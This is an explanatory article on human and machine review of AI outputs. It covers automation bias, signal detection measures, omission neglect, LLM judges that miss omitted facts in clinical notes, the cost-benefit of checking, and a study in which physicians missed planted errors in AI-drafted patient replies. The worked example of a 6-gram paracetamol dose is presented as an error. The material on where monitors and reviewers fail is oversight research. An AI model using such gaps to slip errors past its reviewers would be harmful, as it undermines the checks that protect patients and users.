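# How well people catch errors and omissions in AI outputs, and what checking costs

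## Errors, omissions and how detection is measured

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what a language model has written before anyone relies on it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text and computer code, but some of it is wrong or incomplete. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician who approves an AI-drafted message to a patient as the "final filter", and cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of such material. Research on human review measures how often reviewers notice errors and omissions, and how long checking takes.

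One such message might come from a woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, who asks her clinic what she can take for a sore knee. A language model drafts the answer, and her doctor has to approve it. The draft recommends up to 6 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) a day, when the usual adult maximum is 4 grams. It also omits a warning against ibuprofen, which many people keep at home for sore joints and which raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone on warfarin. Researchers have put physicians in a similar position, using drafts with planted errors.

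The 6 grams is an inaccuracy, meaning a statement in an output that is false or contradicts the source. The term includes invented content, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote, so it covers what most people call hallucinations. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. The doctor can find the inaccuracy by comparing the number with what she remembers or with a drug reference. She may do this carelessly or skip it, but the number she needs to check is in the output.

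The missing ibuprofen warning is an omission, meaning information that the task required but the output left out. The doctor can't catch it just by checking each statement in the message. She has to recall or look up that this patient takes warfarin, know that ibuprofen is dangerous with it, judge that the message ought to mention this, and notice that it doesn't. If she corrects only the dose, the message will still be unsafe even though every sentence in it is true.

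Whether something counts as an omission depends on the task and the wording. A reply about a sore knee doesn't need the patient's vaccination record, so leaving it out is not an omission. If the draft had told her that any other painkiller was fine as well, the same danger would have been an inaccuracy, and the doctor would have had a sentence to object to.

Reiter's *Dont ignore omissions!* describes the usual way of finding inaccuracies in generated text, which is to split the text into separate claims and check each one. To find omissions, someone must first list what the text should have contained. This is easy for a translation, if one assumes that everything in the original should be translated. A summary leaves out most of its source by design, so someone who knows the field must decide which content is essential, and experts may well disagree.

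Reiter thinks this difficulty is one reason why researchers study omissions less than hallucinations. His quick keyword search of the papers from ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, returned 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission. Yet omissions can be both common and harmful, at least in medicine. He cites work by Wu and colleagues on 100 real medical cases, in which models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of cases, and 76% of these were omissions. Those figures don't measure how many of the omissions a doctor would have caught.

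Part of the answer may be whether anything prompts the doctor to look. A flag is any mark that indicates to a reviewer that all or part of an output may be wrong, such as a coloured highlight on the dose or a warning above the message. A silent defect is an error that no failed test, warning or other visible sign reveals. The term comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people working with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on its own. In that study, silent defects were faults in code that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The study compared them with visible failures, where the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem.

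Both errors in the reply to the patient are currently silent defects. If the clinic's software highlights "6 grams", the inaccuracy is no longer silent. The omission is harder to mark because there are no words to highlight. A general reminder to check for drug interactions is about the closest substitute.

### Automation bias and the other "omission error"

Concern about people deferring to machines is older than language models. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aircraft cockpits, where computers took over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew with computerised displays. They used the term automation bias for errors that occur when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, when they follow the system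 instead of looking for evidence themselves.

This research also uses the term "omission error", but with a different meaning. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction without verifying it, or in spite of contrary evidence. Both terms describe what a person does, whereas "omission" and "inaccuracy" as defined above describe what is wrong with a text. For example, if the clinic runs a dose-checking program over the draft and a doctor lets the 6 grams through because the program raised no alert, she has made an omission error in the aviation sense, but what she missed is an inaccuracy.

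In Skitka's experiment, 80 students at a simulated flight display used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average.

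Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain this, because the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with the aid and 84 without it. The joystick task took up much of their attention, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a doctor reading a message at her desk. However, an effect in the same direction has been found in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose decision-support software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no such software.

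The prescribing study also shows why the two senses need separating. Participants made 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors when the software was wrong, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions tested. These omission errors were prescribing errors that participants failed to detect when no alert appeared, so the figure is not evidence that people overlook missing information in a text more readily than false information.

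Later writers use automation bias more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to any tendency of users to rely too much on AI systems. A more exact word for the outcome is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. The doctor who approves the 6 grams has over-relied on the draft, whether she deferred to it, was tired, or did not know the maximum dose. Researchers can count overreliance from approved messages alone. To show automation bias, they also need to know how people would have done without the system, which Skitka measured with an unaided group.

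### Ratings, detection and correction

Studies of human review measure at least three different things, and the results often look more comparable than they are.

Some researchers ask people to rate how accurate an output is. If the doctor gives the draft four out of five, she may have spotted the wrong dose or just disliked the tone. Other researchers use planted errors, which they insert so that they know what reviewers should find. They report a detection rate, the share of erroneous outputs in which the reviewer notices the error. A third group examines the finished work for residual errors, which are the only one of the three measures that directly concerns the patient because they are still in the message the doctor sends.

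A person may notice an error and still leave it in. Dissanayake and colleagues observed this by following each attempt from the first check to the final code. Their 36 participants produced 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 35 of these, participants ran a test or gathered other evidence that exposed the defect. They misread the evidence in five attempts and recognised the defect in the other 30, but left four of those 30 defects unresolved. They resolved two more defects by other routes, bringing the total resolved to 28 of 71, or 39%. If the researchers had counted every attempt that produced revealing evidence as a success, the figure would have been 49%.

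Participants' own ratings would have made detection look even better. After 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioral oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the fault).

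Even two detection rates may not be comparable, because each depends on which errors the researchers planted. In the same study, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, a spread the researchers did not anticipate from their pilot. Testing only the easier task would have made human review look fairly effective.

Residual error also depends on how bad the drafts were. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A low residual rate can come from attentive reviewers or from good drafts. For example, reviewers who catch and fix half of all faulty drafts will leave five faulty drafts in 100 if ten were faulty to begin with, and 20 if 40 were.

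### False alarms and the measurement of sensitivity

A detection rate is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who marks every output as faulty scores 100%. Researchers therefore also need the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly marks as faulty. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human overseers who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

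In signal detection theory, as described in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), each item gives the observer a varying amount of evidence. For the doctor, this would be how wrong a draft seems to her. Faulty drafts seem more wrong than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some faulty drafts read well and some correct ones look odd. The doctor marks a draft as faulty when its apparent wrongness exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Her hit rate (another name for the detection rate) and her false alarm rate depend on how far apart the two groups are and where she sets the threshold.

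Two formulas separate these influences. In both, H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84.

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d' (read "d-prime"), measures sensitivity as the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from correct ones. The second, c, gives the position of the criterion. A value of 0 means the reviewer favours neither answer, a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to mark outputs as faulty, and a negative value means the reviewer does so readily.

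Suppose a clinic adds a warning that AI drafts may contain mistakes. Before the warning, doctors mark 60% of the faulty drafts and 20% of the correct ones as faulty. Afterwards, they mark more of the faulty drafts (80%), but also more of the correct ones (40%).

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With the warning | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

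The warning does not change sensitivity. With the warning, d' is 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095, a calculation shown with the same values on a teaching page from McMaster University. Without it, d' is 0.253 − (−0.842), which is also 1.095. Only c changes, which means the warning makes the doctors more suspicious but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The warning's practical effect depends on how common errors are. If ten of 100 drafts are faulty, the doctors catch six of them without the warning and eight with it, but they also wrongly flag 18 correct drafts without the warning and 36 with it. The share of drafts they judge correctly falls from 78% to 62%, whereas in a batch with equal numbers of faulty and correct drafts it would have stayed at 70%. The percentage of correct judgements is therefore a poor guide to skill.

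More suspicion can still be worthwhile. If the two extra catches are overdoses, a clinic may gladly accept 18 needless second looks. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that radiologists were taught to use the distinction between sensitivity and criterion by examining all images with a lenient criterion first, then re-examining the positive ones with a strict criterion. The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has drifted. Remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

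d' is independent of the criterion only if the evidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for both correct and faulty outputs. Researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no answers alone. They can test it with graded ratings, because each step on the scale serves as a separate criterion with its own hit rate and false alarm rate. Accuracy ratings can therefore serve this purpose, provided that reviewers rate correct outputs as well as faulty ones. If a study shows people only faulty outputs, it has no false alarm rate, and a high detection rate could reflect either skill or a general tendency to suspect errors.

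A false alarm about an omission means calling a complete draft incomplete, so the false alarm rate depends on whose list of required content is used. Suppose a doctor objects that the reply about the sore knee doesn't say when to come back for an examination. The doctor has found an omission if the list includes that advice; otherwise, the objection is a false alarm. To compare detection of omissions with detection of inaccuracies, researchers therefore need to settle the list before any reviewer sees a draft.

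## Why missing information is hard to notice, and when checking pays

To notice that the reply about the sore knee lacks a warning against ibuprofen, the doctor has to think of the warning herself. Several lines of psychological research suggest that people often fail to do this. Omission blindness, the idea that reviewers miss what an output leaves out more often than what it gets wrong, is a prediction based on this research. The research did not involve AI output, so it did not test the prediction.

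### Learning and searching by absence

Animals and people learn faster when the presence of a feature signals a reward than when its absence does, which is called the feature-positive effect. In a typical experiment, they have to learn which of two displays earns a reward. The displays are identical except that one has an extra feature, such as a dot. Learners succeed faster when the dot is on the rewarded display than when it is on the other one and they have to treat its absence as the signal. Researchers have found the effect in several animal species, in children and in adults, although at least one attempt to repeat it with young children failed.

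Visual search shows a similar imbalance. People find a circle with a line through it among plain circles equally fast, however many plain circles there are. When they look for the one plain circle among circles with lines, each extra circle adds to the search time, which suggests that they inspect the circles one by one.

The comparison with reviewing text is loose. A wrong dose doesn't stand out in a message the way a crossed circle stands out among plain ones, because "6 grams" looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know the maximum dose.

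Research on consumers is closer to the doctor's situation. Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu use the term "omission neglect" for people's failure to react to missing information. For example, someone who reads a favourable description of a camera that leaves out the battery life will tend to judge the camera on what the description covers, and too confidently. People become more cautious when something draws their attention to the gap, such as a description of another camera that gives the battery life. A doctor who had just read a good reply to a different patient on warfarin might notice the missing warning for the same reason.

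### The fault-tree experiment

The best-known experiment on missing information concerns cars and uses fault trees, diagrams in which engineers sort a system's possible failures into categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) examined how drawing such a tree differently changes people's estimates.

Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named categories (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two shorter versions each left out three of the named categories. Each college student saw one version and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell into each category. The instructions warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

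Students who kept the missing causes in mind should have added those causes' share to "All Other Problems", and the full-tree group's estimates show how large that share was. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report the results in a later chapter in *Facts vs. Fears*.

| Group and missing categories | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" expected with the short tree | "Other" as estimated |
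|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The full tree went to 93 students and the short trees to 29 and 26. When the starting, ignition and mischief categories were missing, students moved only about 16% of those categories' share to "All Other Problems". They gave the rest to the other categories still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a short tree also thought that starting failures were less likely overall. The doctor would make the equivalent mistake by thinking a treatment safer because the draft lists fewer of its dangers.

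Professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, transferred about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing categories as the students, but these figures suggest the mechanics were somewhat more sensitive. The samples were small, with only 13 mechanics seeing the full tree and 16 the short one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

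It is less clear why people adjust so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations: availability (unlisted causes don't come to mind), ambiguity (people are unsure which category a cause belongs to) and credibility (people trust the tree to list whatever matters). The difference would matter in a clinic, because a doctor who doesn't think of ibuprofen needs a reminder, while one who assumes that such a polished draft must be complete needs a reason to doubt it.

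The experiment shows that people react weakly to missing information, even when told in the instructions that something is probably missing. It doesn't show that they react more weakly to missing than to false information, because no group saw a tree with a false category. Participants also divided up percentages and never had to say what was missing.

### Rare targets and targets in plain view

People also miss things they look straight at. Road accident researchers call these "looked but failed to see" errors, as when a driver looks towards an oncoming motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted a small picture of a gorilla into one of the scans. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

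Such misses are more common when there is rarely anything to find. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The same group later traced this mainly to a shift in criterion, meaning that people who rarely see a target become more willing to answer "no". A doctor who has approved 50 good drafts in a row may likewise become more willing to approve the next one.

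These findings predict that people will miss errors in general, not omissions in particular. The gorilla and the tools were present in the images, so the doctor could miss the stated 6 grams for the same reasons as the missing warning. Rarity would make omissions harder to notice than inaccuracies only where omissions are rarer. In the medical cases that Reiter cites, most of the seriously harmful responses were omissions, so rarity might even make inaccuracies harder to notice.

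### Language models that look for missing text

The asymmetry is much better documented in language models than in people. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, then asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A simple program could have solved every task by comparing the two versions.

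Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share of its listed lines that are missing. They needed both because a model could list every missing line by copying out the whole original. The best of the 14 models averaged 71.2 out of 100.

The researchers also ran a reversed test on three of the models, inserting lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and code changes instead of deleting lines. All three models scored around 99.5 on the poems with insertions, compared with 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 on the poems with deletions. Part of this gap is probably due to the choice of insertions, since a line about Hogwarts looks out of place in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original. A subtly altered line would have made a fairer comparison.

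Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of text to the others. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The three models' average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3, from 40.2 to 62.1 and from 35.5 to 52.1. However, only someone who already knows where the gap is can add the marker.

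The models in *AbsenceBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and deleting lines from a poem is very different from leaving a drug allergy out of a medical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested the more realistic task. LLM judges, which are language models that check the output of other models, compared notes of medical consultations with the transcripts. Fox's contact address is at Composo, which uses one of the tested judges in its own production evaluations and so has a commercial interest in the problem and in any remedy for it.

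Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a clean note, which they had checked against a list of facts from the transcript, and a version of it with one planted error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in the other 202 it was a false addition or an altered statement. They then tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

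The main measure was how often a judge rated a flawed note below the same note without the flaw. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the versions showed the same gap when the researchers ran them on a model from a different family.

In practice a judge sees one note, with no complete version to compare it with, and the results were worse in this setup. The two yes-or-no versions with instructions to look for missing information flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Across the designs, adding that instruction raised both detection and false alarms. The imaginary clinic warning in the previous section had the same effect on doctors.

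The eight versions could not reason before answering. When Fox and colleagues gave one of them a large reasoning allowance, its score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. Its score for added and altered content also rose, so a gap between the two scores remained.

### Turning an omission into a list of checks

What did help was to stop asking whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues replaced that open question with a series of closed ones:

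1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically relevant facts. This gave about 39 facts per note.
2. Another step removes facts that are duplicated or that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
3. A model looks for each remaining fact in the note and records whether it is there in full, in part or not at all.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

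For the reply about the sore knee, the list would include "takes warfarin" and, if whoever wrote the list knew enough, "must avoid ibuprofen". A checker would then know to look for the warning.

The list alone helped only slightly. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. The final step also matters, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission.

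A second method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt-writing program. The model lists the facts, checks them and scores the note out of ten, and any score below ten counts as a flag. The d' values, which measure sensitivity as in the previous section, are calculated from the two rates above them.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
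| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| d' | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of the flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The yes-or-no judge that flagged 42% of notes with omissions has a d' of about 0.27, so both methods are a real improvement over it. The two methods are about equally sensitive, and the single prompt catches more omissions largely because it flags notes more readily. These values are rough because the false alarm rates are based on three and seven notes out of 112.

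Both methods still miss most of the faulty notes. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look, though one could argue that these notes aren't really incomplete. The separate steps were also poor at recognising added or altered content, so anyone using them would need another check for inaccuracies.

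The results changed considerably on 261 notes from commercial products, taken from the same authors' audit of deployed systems. With the original thresholds, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those where the audit had found nothing wrong. The separate steps flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

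The test may also be circular, because the remedy resembles the way the researchers built it. They answer that a separately written fact-checking procedure, with different prompts, ranked the pairs about equally well. They also asked a physician to decide ten cases in which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and the physician sided with the separate steps every time. The physician didn't know which system had produced which answer, but was one of the paper's authors.

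A result about machine judges is not evidence about people. Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the architecture of language models, and they think models fail at this task for different reasons than humans would. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies. The results about machine judges also don't show that a doctor would find more omissions with a list of facts beside her, although she could follow the same steps.

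### When a check is worth its cost

Going through a list takes time, and so does any other careful check. A reviewer who skips it may be careless, or may have judged that it isn't worth the effort. A simple rule describes that judgement. Checking an output pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds an error that is there, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of looking.

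Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error, a check finds 40% of the errors, each one found saves £200, and a check costs £3 of the reviewer's time. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × £200 = £4, so checking gains £1 per draft. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, the benefit falls to 0.02 × 0.4 × £200 = £1.60, and checking loses £1.40 per draft. With these figures, checking breaks even at an error rate of 3.75%.

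When 2% of drafts contain an error, approving every draft unread is cheaper than checking. Unchecked errors cost an average of £4 per draft. Checking costs £3 per draft, and the errors it misses cost another £2.40, for a total of £5.40. But a reviewer who approves everything will accept all 20 faulty drafts in 1,000, and a researcher would count each of them as overreliance. Checking becomes the cheaper policy if a missed error costs £2,000 instead of £200, because each £3 check then saves an average of £16.

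False alarms reduce the value of checking. If the reviewer in the 5% example wrongly objects to one in ten correct drafts, and each of these objections costs £10 to sort out, this adds an average of 95p per draft and leaves a gain of 5p. If people search as they did in Wolfe's experiment, d also falls as p falls, so checking for rare errors is worth even less.

If a check finds only 20% of omissions, then at the same cost and loss it pays for itself only when more than 7.5% of drafts have one. A list of required content might raise the detection rate to 70% but increase the cost to £5. At an error rate of 5%, the list would gain £2 per draft, compared with £1 for the quick check. At 2%, it would lose £2.20 per draft, more than the quick check would. These numbers are invented, but they show why a method that finds more errors isn't always worth using.

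In practice, reviewers seldom know p or d. They don't see the errors they miss, so a poor reviewer may conclude that the drafts are good. The person who does the checking may also not be the one who bears the loss. A doctor with a full inbox may not think a check is worth the time, even when it is worthwhile overall, because it is the patient who has the bleed if an error is missed.

### Experiments on effort and overreliance

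The rule describes when checking is worthwhile, but people may not behave accordingly. By 2023, experiments had often found that people accept wrong AI answers just as readily when the system explains them. Some researchers blamed this overreliance on cognitive bias or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a cost-benefit account instead, in which people decide whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort.

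In their five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance on difficult mazes, where checking the answer unaided took a lot of work, but made little difference on easy ones. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Participants therefore responded to both c and L in the rule.

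Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld later reached a compatible view in *In Search of Verifiability*, a review of research on AI explanations. They argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't let them do this.

Mazes are a favourable case for this account because anyone who traces the route can see for certain whether the exit is right. But a doctor who has checked every sentence of a draft still doesn't know whether it is complete. The maze participants also earned the reward for accuracy themselves.

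The account might also explain why Skitka's students missed events that their automated aid failed to announce, since looking away from the joystick task took effort. But Skitka did not vary that effort, so simple inattention could explain her results equally well.

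## Experiments with errors planted in written answers

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 practising primary care physicians answer 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, which were not marked.

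### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. A news report, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, describes the four errors:

- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
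- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

The typo and the vaccination advice are inaccuracies by the definitions used here. The errors in the other two drafts are omissions, because those drafts left out an urgent warning.

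Each error was handled inadequately by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four. Review reduced the share of replies with an error from 22% to about 15%.

Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least four others edited the draft but left the error in, so a clinic can't take edits as proof that someone checked the content.

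The researchers judged the replies by these edits, so a physician who saw the typo and thought it harmless would count as having missed it. The results therefore measure correction and may understate how much the physicians noticed. The published summaries cover only the four faulty drafts. Without a count of needless changes to the other 14, readers can't calculate d' or tell whether a physician who corrected the errors was good at recognizing them or just inclined to change drafts.

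Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply with an error. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but trusting the drafts overall doesn't help anyone find the four flawed ones.

Biro and colleagues suspect that the large number of sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. This would fit Wolfe's experiments, in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. Biro's team also mentions overwork and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis after reading a plausible one. Researchers would have to vary the workload or the share of faulty drafts to tell these explanations apart.

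If lapses in vigilance explain the missed errors, physicians may do worse in a real inbox with fewer errors. But they may also read more carefully when the patient is real. The drafts date from April 2025 or earlier, and a newer model might make fewer errors. Their age matters less, though, because the experiment tests how physicians handle drafts that contain errors.

### Whether the physicians missed more omissions

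Fox and colleagues, whose machine judges did very badly on omissions, read Biro's results as showing that people don't share this weakness. They write that physicians caught "about a quarter to a third of each" kind of error. The published figures are detailed enough to check this claim.

Medical Economics reports that 15 of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed the errors in 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, which comes to about 53 misses across all 20 physicians. That leaves about 38 misses for the other three errors. Since at least 13 physicians missed each error, probably no more than 13 missed each of those three.

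| Error | Kind | Physicians who fixed it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in drug name | Inaccuracy | About 7 |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Inaccuracy | About 7 |
| Signs of a blood clot | Omission | About 7 |
| Ketoacidosis | Omission | 5 |

The three counts of seven are inferences, and one may be off by one. By these numbers, the physicians fixed 14 of the 40 inaccuracies (35%) and 12 of the 40 omissions (30%). Fox and colleagues describe the results correctly.

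The 95% confidence interval for the five-point difference runs from a detection rate roughly 15 points higher for omissions to one roughly 25 points higher for inaccuracies. The data are therefore compatible with people catching omissions as often as inaccuracies, and also with a gap that would matter a great deal in a clinic.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 80 decisions were independent and the four errors were typical of their kinds. Individual errors can differ greatly, as the tasks in Dissanayake's coding study did. If the kind of error made no difference, and detection rates for individual errors were spread evenly from 10% to 70%, a study with two errors of each kind would still show a gap of at least 12 points between the two kinds about half the time, however many physicians took part.

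Planting more errors would make it easier to detect a difference between how physicians handle omissions and inaccuracies. Researchers need about 350 decisions on each kind of error to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40%. With 20 physicians, each would have to review about 18 drafts with omissions and 18 with inaccuracies, which is twice the total number of drafts in Biro's experiment, including those without errors.

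The labels are also open to dispute. If the reply attributed the child's illness to a stomach bug, it contained a false statement the physicians could object to, as well as omitting a warning. The message about the child also described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, which could have alerted the physicians to the omission. A message about a sore knee would not remind a doctor of ibuprofen in the same way. The two inaccuracies were also unusual, because readers easily skim over a typo and the vaccination advice had once been right.

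Biro's results suggest that physicians' detection rates for omissions and other errors differ less than those of machine judges. Fox and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to score notes for accuracy and completeness, and it flagged 59% of the notes with added or altered content but only 5% of those with an omission. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same instructions, flagged 91% and 20%. If the physicians' rates had differed that much, even four errors would probably have been enough to show it.

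### Other measurements of human reviewers

Direct comparisons may be scarce partly because omissions are hard to plant. A researcher can create an inaccuracy by changing a number, but creating an omission requires removing every trace of a fact and leaving a text that still reads naturally. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed verification.

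They also collected the published figures on human reviewers that they could find. Besides Biro's study, these come from three sources, all medical:

- Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) had two physicians judge texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which each text is either correct or contains one substituted piece of false content.
- Bedi and colleagues (2026) measured how many omissions clinicians found with the source document beside them.
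- Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 radiologists on missing words that a reader can detect from the text alone.

| Study | Reviewers | Inaccuracies caught | Omissions caught | False alarms | Source at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | About 35% | About 30% | No figure | Yes, the patient's message |
| MEDEC | 2 physicians | 81% and 69% of texts judged correctly | Not tested | Counted within the accuracy figure | No |
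| Bedi and colleagues | Clinicians | No figure | 50.4% | No figure | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | No figure | 42% to 92%, mean 61.8% | No figure | Not needed |

Only Biro's study allows a comparison of how the same reviewers did on the two kinds of error. Comparing figures within a column across studies is unsafe because the tasks differ in almost every way. For example, the MEDEC figures are the share of all texts that the physicians classified correctly, not a detection rate.

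The table still gives a rough range. Clinicians who had the source in front of them found only half of the omissions, a figure Fox and colleagues consider an optimistic upper bound. The best radiologist caught more than twice as many missing words as the worst, which suggests that the choice of reviewer can matter as much as the kind of error. Fox and colleagues found no published figure on whether people notice when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note, the case their own methods could not handle.

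False alarms are especially hard to confirm. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians reviewed an automated judge's flags and reached only fair agreement about which were correct (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If experts disagree that much, some of the misses and false alarms that researchers count will be differences of opinion.

In law, the case for omission blindness rests on argument rather than experiment. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' reliance on AI, contrasts invented citations, which a lawyer can look up in a legal database, with a binding precedent that the draft omits. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the paper argues that a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research, and that reading the draft can't be enough "even in principle".

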